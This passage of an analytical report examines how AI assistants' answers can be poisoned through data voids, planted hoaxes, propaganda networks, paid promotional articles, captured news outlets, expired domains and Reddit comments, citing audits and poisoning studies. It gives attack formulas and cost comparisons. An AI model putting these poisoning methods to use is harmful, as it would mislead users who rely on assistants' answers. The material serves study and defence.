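### How the companies responded

Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google changed its published definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break Google's spam rules may rank lower or disappear from its results.

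PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes the change as a clarification of existing rules. Ticong's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (2026) reports that Google said the same. By Google's account, then, it was already enforcing these rules when Germain's article reached AI Overviews.

Google's spam rules prohibit publishing large numbers of unoriginal pages to gain rankings, and republishing other sites' articles without adding anything, which is a fair description of the Pravda network. A single invented article is harder to catch because it looks like an ordinary blog post and counts as spam because of its author's intent. The rules also don't affect other companies' assistants, except where those assistants use Google's results.

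When Gizmodo repeated the test, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists had a reputation for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first gave an imaginary ranking of famous reporters. When asked again for real information, it said Germain's title was false and linked to his page and to later posts about the experiment.

The companies may have fixed something, but the improvement could also have happened without them. News coverage of Germain's experiment had filled the data void, so a search now found pages explaining the hoax. A better retest would use a new made-up claim that no journalist had debunked. The question about the traffic police came close to this test, and Google answered it wrongly.

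### Why an uncontested invention is the easiest case

Ron Stoner describes a similar hoax on his own website, in which he claimed to be the world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a real card game published in 1994. He chose the game because, as far as he knows, it has no world championship, so nothing would contradict him. He registered the domain 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release, written by a language model, about his victory in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about the victory to the game's Wikipedia article, citing 6nimmt.com. The work took about twenty minutes. Several leading models named him when he asked who the world champion was.

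A false claim of this kind can easily get into an assistant's answer. The model has learned nothing about the subject in training, so it has to rely on search, and few pages compete for a place in the results. Stoner guessed that the internet had about ten meaningful sources relevant to his question, and Gizmodo found that Google's figures for searches about journalists eating hot dogs were a flat line. The pages that do appear are unlikely to contradict the claim, because nobody writes an article to report that a card game has no champion. The wording of the question also implies that a champion exists.

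Ranking sources by credibility wouldn't have helped much, because there were almost no better pages to put first. The invented reservoir closure is similar but has more serious consequences, although a council notice could contradict the claim.

These hoaxes therefore show that one page from an unknown site can determine an answer when it is almost the only source, but not that it could overturn a well-documented fact. In his advice to users, Germain similarly expects assistants to be good at explaining Plato's ideas, which a huge number of sources describe in the same way, but unreliable for product recommendations, breaking news and local businesses.

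Stoner thinks Wikipedia was important to his success. The Wikipedia article and the press release seemed to corroborate each other, although one was just citing the other. Chen and colleagues' most effective laboratory attack relied on a similar chain of citations. The game's Wikipedia article also probably ranks near the top for questions about the game, so the edit gave his claim a second way into the results. The edit may have helped, but Stoner doesn't report trying the website without it. It probably wasn't necessary, since Germain succeeded with only a page on his own site.

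The false paragraph stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until 2026, when someone removed it within minutes of Stoner publishing his account. He expects every model trained on a copy from that period to have absorbed the claim. One paragraph seems unlikely to be enough, because researchers used thousands of planted comments or hundreds of false statements about each fact in the training experiments on false beliefs.

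Stoner suggests that developers look for recent Wikipedia additions that cite only one source, with a domain registered at about the same time as the addition. This check would have caught his own edit without anyone having to know whether the championship was real. An attacker could avoid it by registering the domain a year early, though that would take some planning.

### An invented disease

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an illness called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that they uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. The studies are no longer online.

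Bixonimania is a disease that a researcher made up to test AI. Several popular chatbots might have suggested it to someone with sore, itchy eyes, according to the introduction to Scientific American's interview with her, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* names ChatGPT as one of these chatbots.

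This result is more worrying than the championships result, because few people ask about hot-dog champions, while sore eyes are a common complaint. The invented disease appeared in answers even though good medical sources document many real causes of sore eyes. It did have an advantage over a claim in a blog post, because it was described in what looked like scientific papers. A few examples can't show how often patients would have seen the name, though, and an assistant that mentions an unlikely diagnosis in a long list does less harm than one that recommends treatment for it.

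### Invented companies

Marketing firms have also run tests with fictional businesses. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports a test of eight AI products, whose answers to questions about an invented brand, Xarumei, were graded. In the first phase, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 got 53 or 54 of 56 questions right, sometimes by answering that what they were asked about didn't exist. Gemini often refused to treat the brand as real. Copilot handled neutral questions but did badly when the question assumed something false, such as that everyone was praising Xarumei.

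Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused the invented brand Xarumei with Xiaomi, a real company, and said that Xarumei made smartphones. Nobody had planted that claim, so a wrong answer about an invented brand doesn't always mean that a false page influenced the assistant. Testers need to check whether the wrong details match the planted ones.

In a later experiment by Fractl, a digital marketing agency, models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). This is the highest rate in the experiment, so the typical rate may have been much lower. Roughly half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice, so a single screenshot of a wrong answer is weak evidence of how often users would get that answer.

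### The dispute over the Pravda network

Propaganda is harder for an attacker to plant than an invented championship, because journalists and fact-checkers write about many of the same subjects. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Each chatbot received a neutral question about each claim, a question that assumed it was true, and a request written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of these requests included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards.

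The analysts judged that 33.55% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Some apparently straightforward questions produced false answers. Four chatbots, citing Pravda articles, said that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, but a Russian influence operation had staged the video of the burning. Six chatbots repeated a false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Trump's social network, Truth Social.

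*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025) reported far fewer false answers. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through their ordinary web interfaces, running each of 13 prompts on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
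| Date | Published in March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45, about 15 false claims | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a note of caution | Confirming the claim |
| Answers that failed | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The two studies' results differ much more on how often chatbots gave false answers than on how often they linked to Pravda's pages. In the Harvard study, only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim.

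Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap. An answer that repeated a claim and merely urged caution would fail NewsGuard's test but could pass the Harvard one. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of failing to separate chatbots that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. This isn't quite fair, because under NewsGuard's published rules an answer that identified the claim as misinformation counted as a debunk.

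Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, about a third presented its sites among conflicting reports. Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. A reader told that reports conflict might well conclude that the false claim has a reasonable chance of being true, so counting all these answers as successes seems generous.

The prompts also differed. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or were deliberate attempts to elicit misinformation, and the rest were neutral. NewsGuard gives one overall rate for all three styles, so it is unclear how often the chatbots failed on neutral questions. It also withheld the results for individual chatbots. If the less widely used ones did worst, the rate for the four in the Harvard study could have been well below 33%.

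The companies may also have responded to NewsGuard's report. The Harvard team ran its test about six weeks after the report came out, using five of the same prompts, and Sadeghi later found that some chatbots had stopped citing the network. Part of the fall from 33% to 5% could be a real improvement that the first audit helped bring about.

The Harvard study has its own weaknesses. Its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, each asked 32 times, and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again. Repeating the prompts made the results for those prompts more reliable but did not test other false claims. The assistants also differed greatly, which the averages do not show. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and its verdicts differed 17% of the time when a prompt was repeated, compared with 3% to 4% for the others. Nearly all of the Pravda links came from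 Copilot, which must have included them in roughly 30% of its answers.

### Data voids or deliberate manipulation

Alyukov and colleagues used their prompts to test why chatbots cited Pravda. Three prompts were about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had debunked, and none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. The five prompts from NewsGuard produced Pravda links in 14 of 160 answers. Another five, based on very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, produced them in 20 of 160.

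The researchers conclude that chatbots cited the network because little else existed on those subjects. They reject the more popular explanation, "LLM grooming", in which Russia floods the web with articles so that language models will repeat them. Their explanation also fits the hot-dog and card-game hoaxes. But a data void and a deliberate campaign can both contribute. The network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year by one estimate, and anyone publishing that much will fill many data voids, intentionally or not.

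The researchers reply that Pravda mostly translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, regardless of Western coverage. If its operators were targeting data voids, they would presumably concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' strategy, but it makes little difference to a user who gets a false answer.

If data voids are the main problem, reliable outlets can help by covering neglected subjects, and search engines can warn users when good sources are scarce. Blocking Pravda's domains would do less, as NewsGuard also points out, because the network copies its claims from Russian state media and other sources that would still be online.

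This copying also makes it hard to blame Pravda for the 33% of answers that repeated a false claim. Only 56 answers linked to the network, so at least 95 of the 151 that repeated a false claim had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots didn't cite sources and could have used Pravda's articles without showing it. Other chatbots probably found the claims elsewhere. NewsGuard's statement that all 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems" goes far beyond its evidence, which is that chatbots cited 92 different articles.

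Neither audit can show whether training on Pravda's articles changed the models, because a link shows only that a search found the page. To study training, the researchers would have to switch search off, as DFRLab did when it tested Llama.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini used the network's content without disclosing its Russian connections, even though they cited reports that proved those connections.

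Neither audit's rate applies to everyday questions. Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users would rarely see Russian disinformation, since they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. They suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on what people ask, so that others could check this.

### Paid articles on trusted platforms

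Businesses have a more regular reason than governments to influence everyday answers. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Firms now sell this kind of influence as generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and placing web pages so that AI assistants will use them. In March 2026, a Chinese television programme showed a GEO service that, within days, got major assistants to recommend a fictional product as the best of its kind.

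In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one GEO operation and checked how often AI assistants cited its articles. They studied Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai, three Chinese platforms where account holders can post articles. They paid a GEO vendor to promote a fictional company, which revealed two accounts that certainly belonged to the operation. They then collected the names of other clients from those accounts' articles and searched the platforms for them.

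The software added accounts to the network if they showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients, sharing titles with another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. It repeated the search with the clients of each new account it examined. The team found 3,755 accounts and analysed 1,985 of them, which had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. A person checked a sample of accounts and found that about 92% of those the software had accepted belonged to the network.

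Hardly anyone follows these accounts. The median Bilibili account had nine followers, although many accounts had names like those of news outlets or experts. Most of the little-known clients sold ordinary goods and services. Product rankings, usually with the client at the top, rose from 16% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

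The researchers next asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network had targeted. They counted the cited pages in three ways. The strictest count included only pages by a known network account. The second added pages on any site if their titles nearly matched a network article's title or if they carried a network account's name. The broadest added every page that mentioned the client, including genuine reviews.

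| Assistant | Network accounts only | With likely copies | With any page naming the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
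| All distinct pages | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

The middle figure of 7.2% is probably the most useful. The 20% includes independent coverage, and without that coverage there is no evidence that ChatGPT cited the network. But the 7.2% misses articles that other sites copied under a new title. None of these figures applies to assistants' citations in general, because the researchers chose questions that the network was trying to influence.

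Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, and 27% of Wenxin's citations in this test came from Baijiahao. Between them, the assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the clients in question, but only 4 of the 391 such accounts on Bilibili. Articles on Baijiahao seem to benefit from the platform's standing with Baidu's search, although no editor has approved them and their authors may have no readers. Giving a whole domain one reputation creates this weakness, and Luo and Chen's count of user-generated pages at the top of search results suggests that it isn't limited to Baidu.

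### Whether the paid articles changed the answers

For a second test, Tang and colleagues asked the assistants about 14 other clients with long-running campaigns. The answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. The clients' rate seems high for little-known companies, but how much the campaigns contributed is unclear, because the study has no record of what the assistants would have answered without them and some of the clients also had genuine press coverage.

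Clients that published more weren't named more often (correlation −0.26, p = 0.37). With 14 clients, the test could have detected only a strong relationship, though a separate test of 40 clients also found no relationship. The client's category mattered far more, but the researchers don't know why. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four others, including cat food.

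Their best evidence of influence is a phrase from a bicycle company's campaign, which described the market as having "one king and four queens", with the company as king. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the company. When asked to rank road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from a Bilibili article by a network account. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the company's title to commercial promotion.

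The articles were less effective when an official public record contradicted them. The network had published pieces defending a stock-advisory company, but 19 of 25 answers about whether the company was reliable mentioned its regulatory penalty. There is no comparable official source on which bicycle brand is best.

Filters that examine one article at a time are unlikely to stop this kind of campaign, because the style of the articles can change. After the television programme, the share of Bilibili articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts instead. An assistant could treat near-identical articles from coordinated accounts as one source, and consider an account's history as well as its platform. This would judge reputation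 more finely than a domain score does, using evidence that doesn't depend on writing style.

### Fake shops

An assistant should find it easier to say where to buy a known brand, since the brand usually has a real website to compare with the fake ones. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a November 2026 test by the company Podqi. The testers asked about 151 brands, asking, for example, which sites were best for buying each brand and whether it had regional websites. They looked for shops that impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold imitations.

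Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of all the answers that included one, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned the user against it. If the three assistants answered equal numbers of questions, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop, which is a high rate for a mistake that could lead to stolen card details.

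The failures were more common for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites. Such questions are closer to a data void than asking where to buy Birkenstock sandals. For instance, a small company may have no German site, and few pages may mention that it lacks one, so a scammer can create a fake one.

A shop's name can also become a data void when the shop closes. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* describes how scammers copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer, after it disappeared as an independent business. The copies then appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Researchers suspected that someone had planted pages to get them there, but the brand's old reputation may have been enough, since people still searched for its name and the real shop was no longer there to outrank the fakes.

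## The case for capturing an established outlet

Someone who wants an assistant to say that a town's reservoir has closed could set up a fake newspaper or take control of the real regional one. Capture can happen through ownership, state direction, payment, infiltration or a technical takeover of the web address. A false page in the captured newspaper probably has more influence than one in a fake newspaper when other pages cover the same subject. It is much less clear that capture is the better method overall, because a Reddit comment, or a new page on a subject nobody else covers, can also change answers and costs almost nothing.

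The argument for capture has five premises:

1. Data filters keep a larger share of the pages on trusted sites.
2. Developers may train a model on those pages several times.
3. Search engines rank trusted sites higher.
4. Models prefer trusted sources when pages disagree.
5. Other sites copy what trusted outlets publish.

The premises about filtering and repetition have weakened since GPT-3, because developers now choose and repeat web pages mostly by scoring their text. A well-linked outlet still has an advantage because Common Crawl collects more of its pages.

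Google's guidance partly supports the premise about search. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (Google, 2024) explains that Google's main ranking systems work on individual pages but also use some site-wide signals. According to new wording in its spam rules, quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google generally presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of its domain. A false article on the regional paper's site would therefore benefit from the quality of the paper's earlier articles until Google had evidence against it.

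The 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured government agencies and newspapers as sources, but repeating a claim from social media could overturn that preference.

### Two formulas and an invented example

For training, what matters is how many times a model reads the claim:

exposures = pages × share kept × repetitions

The number of pages includes copies on other sites. The share kept is the fraction of those pages that survives crawling, filtering and deduplication, and repetitions are the average number of times the model trains on each surviving page.

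For search, the attacker needs two things to happen:

P(answer changes) = P(page retrieved near the top) × P(claim adopted, if retrieved)

The following comparison uses invented numbers. Someone either captures the regional paper or builds new sites, and then publishes the reservoir story.

| | Captured paper | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, including copies | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share kept | 30% | 5% |
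| Repetitions | 2 | 1 |
| Training exposures | 60 | 100 |
| Chance of retrieval near the top | 60% | 10% for one site |
| Chance of adoption, if retrieved | 50% | 30% for one site |
| Chance of changing an answer | 30% | 3% for one site |

In training, each page from the captured paper produces as many exposures as 12 pages from the new sites. The new sites produce more exposures in total because their owner can publish so many pages, and they overtake the paper at 1,200 pages. If filters treated both kinds of site alike and the developer repeated neither, only the number of pages would matter. Judging by the training experiments, neither total would probably be enough to change a belief that other text contradicts.

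In search, the captured paper is ten times as effective as one new site. Several changes would reduce or reverse that advantage:

- If nobody else has written about the reservoir, one new site might have an 80% chance of retrieval and a 40% chance of adoption, or 32% overall. The captured paper might reach 90% and 50%, or 45% overall, so its advantage falls from ten times to 1.4 times.
- If the attacker builds ten new sites and each independently has a 10% chance of retrieval, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The ten sites would overtake the paper if the chance of adoption rose from 30% to 47%, perhaps because some of the retrieved pages agreed with each other.
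- If the council and rival papers deny the story and the chance of adopting the captured paper's version falls to 5%, the paper does no better than one new site did without any denials.

The formulas also leave out cost. If the newspaper costs a thousand times as much as a new site, a tenfold advantage is poor value unless the attacker badly needs to change that answer.

### Ownership and state direction

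Buying a famous outlet is expensive and hard to hide. *Media Capture*, a report by MediaJustice, an advocacy group that opposes concentrated media ownership, lists some recent prices. Jeff Bezos paid $250 million for the Washington Post, and Marc Benioff paid $190 million for Time. Larry Ellison contributed $6 billion to the $8 billion merger of Skydance with Paramount, which owns CBS. These purchases show roughly what ownership costs, but they aren't examples of anyone planting false claims for language models to repeat.

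They also show that many people notice when an owner changes an outlet's direction. According to MediaJustice, hundreds of thousands of people cancelled their subscriptions after Bezos stopped the Post from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and a cartoonist resigned after the paper refused a cartoon about him. Much of the group's evidence comes from other news organisations, which were evidently watching closely. A struggling weekly with two reporters would cost far less, and fewer people would be watching it.

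A government can direct outlets without buying them. But many papers print Chinese state media's text and other sites copy it, so Waight and colleagues' findings on that media are better evidence that controlling a whole media system works than that capturing one outlet does.

The most direct test would ask assistants the same questions before and after an outlet changed hands. Neither Waight and colleagues nor DFRLab did this, and the changes that MediaJustice describes at CBS and the Post are in staffing and coverage, not in chatbots' answers. Because companies update their models all the time, a good study would also need a comparison outlet that kept its owner:

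effect = (S₂ − S₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the shares of answers that favour the new owner's position before and after the sale, on subjects that the sold outlet covers. C₁ and C₂ are the same shares on similar subjects covered mainly by the comparison outlet. If S rose from 20% to 35% while C rose from 20% to 30%, the sale would account for about 5 percentage points of the rise in S. Running the test with search on and then off would help separate the effect on search from the effect on training.

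### Persuading a journalist

Public-relations firms try to use an outlet's reputation without controlling the outlet. Smith (2025), in *PR pros have discovered how to influence the chatbots*, reports that firms now regularly ask AI models about their clients. Some concluded that coverage in authoritative publications, including trade journals and local papers with shrinking readerships, affected the answers far more than a social media campaign or a Reddit thread could. One executive said clients sometimes dismissed a small trade publication because nobody read it any more.

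If the firms are right, an outlet that has lost most of its readers can still be useful to someone who wants to influence AI answers, and it should cost less to buy. However, these firms sell press coverage, and Smith reports their conclusions without measurements. An executive at Edelman, a large public-relations company, also named clients' own web pages as a main influence on AI answers, and a company can publish those without a journalist.

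However, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, cite an industry analysis of over 4 billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Both findings could be correct for different questions. Edelman found that answers about a business technology company's reputation drew on the Wall Street Journal and research from the consultancy Gartner, whereas someone choosing a restaurant may get an answer based on a forum.

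Seeking coverage isn't capture as long as the journalist remains free to refuse. A reporter who is falsely told that the reservoir has closed can phone the council to check, and an honest reporter who does so won't print the story. But a new owner of the outlet could tell the reporter to print it anyway.

### Paid pages on trusted sites

People can pay to put a page on a trusted site without having to persuade a journalist. Publishers often host coupon pages and other material from commercial partners. Search marketers call such an arrangement parasite SEO (search engine optimisation) when its main purpose is to benefit from the host's ranking.

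Google calls publishing outside content on an established site to exploit its ranking "site reputation abuse", and has had a rule against it since May 2024. Google clarified in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that the rule applies even if the host site supervises the pages or partly owns the business behind them. Freelance articles and other outside contributions are allowed unless they are published to exploit the site's ranking.

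Google also looks for sections of a site that are very different from the rest and ranks them as if they were separate sites, so a regional paper's casino reviews shouldn't benefit from its news reporting. A paid article about the reservoir would be harder to detect because it resembles the paper's usual news.

A larger gap is that the rule covers only third-party pages, meaning those created by someone other than the host. If a new owner has the paper's own staff write false stories for its news section, the rule doesn't apply.

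The rule is also weaker in Europe than it was. Publishers complained that Google was penalising them, and the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025. According to Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026), the Commission considers hosting commercial partners' content a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that since 30 August 2026 Google has not applied manual demotions under the rule for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein.

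A paid page that Google's staff have demoted may therefore rank higher for a reader in Paris than for one in London. The same difference could appear in Google's AI answers, which use the same ranking systems. On the other hand, publishers need the income from paid pages, and a newspaper that loses it becomes cheaper to buy.

### Expired domains

If the owner of a domain name stops renewing it, anyone can buy the name and may benefit from the links and reputation it has built up.

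The Hairpin, a website run by women, stopped publishing in 2018, and its domain expired in 2023. According to Search Engine Journal, a Serbian DJ bought the domain and filled the site with AI-generated articles. Some of the old articles stayed up, but under the names of men with no other online presence. The buyer told Wired that he wanted the domain's authority and reputation. By March 2024, Google had removed the site from its index.

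Google (2024) introduced a rule against buying expired domains mainly to manipulate rankings with pages of little value. Its example is a former medical site whose buyer fills it with casino pages. A buyer who kept publishing plausible medical articles, and included a few false ones, would be much harder to catch.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that expired domains can also provide a way into training data. Some datasets of captioned pictures store the pictures' web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. Anyone who has since bought an expired domain on the list can supply different pictures.

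The researchers found that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. Control of 0.1% of another dataset, COYO-700M, would have cost less than $1,000 even on the day it was released. Its creators had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some of the domains had already expired. When the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, they made the trained model misclassify a picture they had chosen in 60% of attempts.

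This attack works because the domain is already on a list, so an abandoned holiday blog would do as well as a newspaper. It's also less useful for planting false text, because Common Crawl's archive stores the text itself. A domain's new owner can't alter pages saved before the sale, and can add new ones only through later crawls.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack. They searched a dataset of 3.3 million pictures for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. They found one, which belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

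### How stories reach the mainstream press

A trusted outlet can publish a misleading story without being captured if its reporters pick the story up elsewhere. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, followed about 146,000 news stories across more than 4,000 websites from January 2022 to July 2023. They classed the sites as reliable, mixed or unreliable, mostly using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

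Their software divided articles into passages of up to 100 words and grouped passages about the same event. A statistical method then used publication dates to infer which site had probably taken each story from which other site. These are the results for reliable sites:

| Type of story | Share of copied stories that came from unreliable sites |
|---|---|
| All stories | 10% |
| Stories covered most by unreliable sites | 44% |
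| Stories critical of vaccines | 51% |
| Stories critical of Ukraine | 53% |

Across all stories, reliable sites took about eight days longer than the average delay of 38 days to pick up a story from an unreliable site, and about a day less than average to pick up one from another reliable site. Editors may have used some of the extra time to check the unreliable sites' stories.

The figures for vaccines and Ukraine cover only articles that the software judged to be critical and copied, so they don't mean that half of what reliable sites published on those subjects came from unreliable sites. Hanley and colleagues also didn't check whether any story was true, and an article that quotes a claim to debunk it can count as a copy. The reliable site most influenced by anti-vaccine stories was Science-Based Medicine, which often quotes anti-vaccine claims. A debunking can still help a false claim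 get into AI answers, as Germain suspected his own BBC article had done for the hot-dog ranking.

Some of these stories came from one of Britain's best-known newspapers. Of the stories in the 44% group that reliable sites copied, 14% came from the Daily Mail, more than from any other site. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the paper's factual reporting as low, so a filter that used those ratings wouldn't trust it, but one that judged outlets by fame or links would.

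The study partly supports the premise that other sites copy trusted outlets. Reliable sites were the source of 60% of the stories that other reliable sites copied and 32% of those that unreliable sites copied. However, even Yahoo, the most copied reliable outlet, supplied only 1.2% of all copied stories, and the Associated Press supplied 0.7%. An outlet's popularity was only weakly related to how often other sites copied it. An attacker who wanted other sites to copy their content would therefore gain more from capturing a news agency or an aggregator than a typical newspaper, but agencies and aggregators would probably be harder to capture.

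State-controlled outlets can also be effective sources. The Russian outlets RT and Sputnik were the most important sources of the stories critical of Ukraine. But Russia created both outlets, so their influence isn't evidence that capturing an established one works.

### Posting on a trusted site

Anyone can take advantage of Reddit's standing with search engines by posting a comment there. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this method on deep-research agents, which are assistants that run many searches and write a long report with citations. They asked three open systems, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 176 questions about 11 subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and dating apps.

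The researchers first recorded which user-generated pages each agent retrieved most often for each subject. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words, recommending an invented product or business, to the excerpt from one of those pages. They didn't post anything on the real sites. The results follow the formula for search, since multiplying the first two columns gives the third:

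| System | Altered page retrieved | Invention mentioned, if retrieved | Invention mentioned overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

One sentence on one page changed roughly a fifth to a third of the reports. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, each ending with about 130 words of promotion. They still mentioned the invention in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had retrieved an altered thread.

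These rates are close to the 30% in the invented example of the captured newspaper, and a Reddit comment costs nothing. But the researchers had chosen subjects that people often discuss on forums. For two groups of questions about muscle and weight-loss supplements, hardly any user-generated pages appeared repeatedly in the results, so the attack had almost no chance of working. In a later test with a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements, the agent recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

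The wording of a false claim can't explain all the differences between subjects. The agents often accepted an invented roadside assistance company but were much less willing to recommend an invented cryptocurrency. None of the questions tested whether a comment could overturn a well-documented fact. The researchers didn't put the same sentence on a newspaper's site, so they can't tell whether a captured outlet would have worked better.

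In *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, by 404 Media, Zhang said that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website "almost the same". If so, the premise that models prefer trusted sources is wrong. But Zhang was speaking in an interview, whereas Schuster and colleagues compared types of source and found clear preferences. Their comparison used plain tables of invented facts, though, and the source might matter less when a model has dozens of pages to summarise.

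Moderators can remove planted comments, but the simulation couldn't measure such removals. A moderator of a Reddit forum about biohacking told 404 Media about a thread in which a supposedly ordinary user asked for health advice and later added a link to an app. The moderator eventually deleted the post, suspecting that the app's makers had written it. The forum also banned discussion of peptides because sellers were posting so many promotions. Triedman pointed out that AI companies are relying on these volunteers' judgement. Reddit says it has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years.

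Wikipedia's editors usually correct vandalism quickly, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history and wasn't exposed for over a decade. Smaller editions may be easier to poison. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time false edits to get into the saved copies of 6.5% of articles in the English edition, and a median of 8.2% across the 36 language editions they studied. However, they thought bans and limits on editing would prevent attacks on that scale.

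Posting on trusted sites is less effective for an attacker if an assistant avoids those sites. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 citations from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's system might read forums without citing them. If it rarely reads them, a Reddit comment is nearly useless against it, and an attacker would have more reason to capture a newspaper.

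### Building a new site instead

When nobody else has covered a subject, one page on an unimportant site can be enough to influence a model's answers, as Germain's hot-dog article showed. Capturing an outlet would add little there. On other subjects, someone can build a new site and try to make it look established.

Hanley and colleagues found 338 sites that looked like local newspapers, with names such as southindynews.com, and often published the same text. All of them belonged to Metric Media, a company that the researchers say uses algorithms to produce articles and promotes right-wing views. A company that builds its own local papers doesn't have to buy out an owner or deal with journalists who object. The researchers didn't test whether assistants cite these sites.

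A new site can also try to get links from trusted ones. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* is a blog post by someone who believed an invented story on the site about a company that bought struggling newspapers and replaced their staff with AI. The blogger noticed that most of the site's other articles took a China-friendly view of subjects such as Taiwan. The post suggests that the site may have published stories about journalism so that journalists would link to them, which would make models and search engines more likely to treat its political articles as reliable. The blogger admits this may be wrong, but the method is plausible because one link from a trusted site can greatly raise a new site's PageRank.

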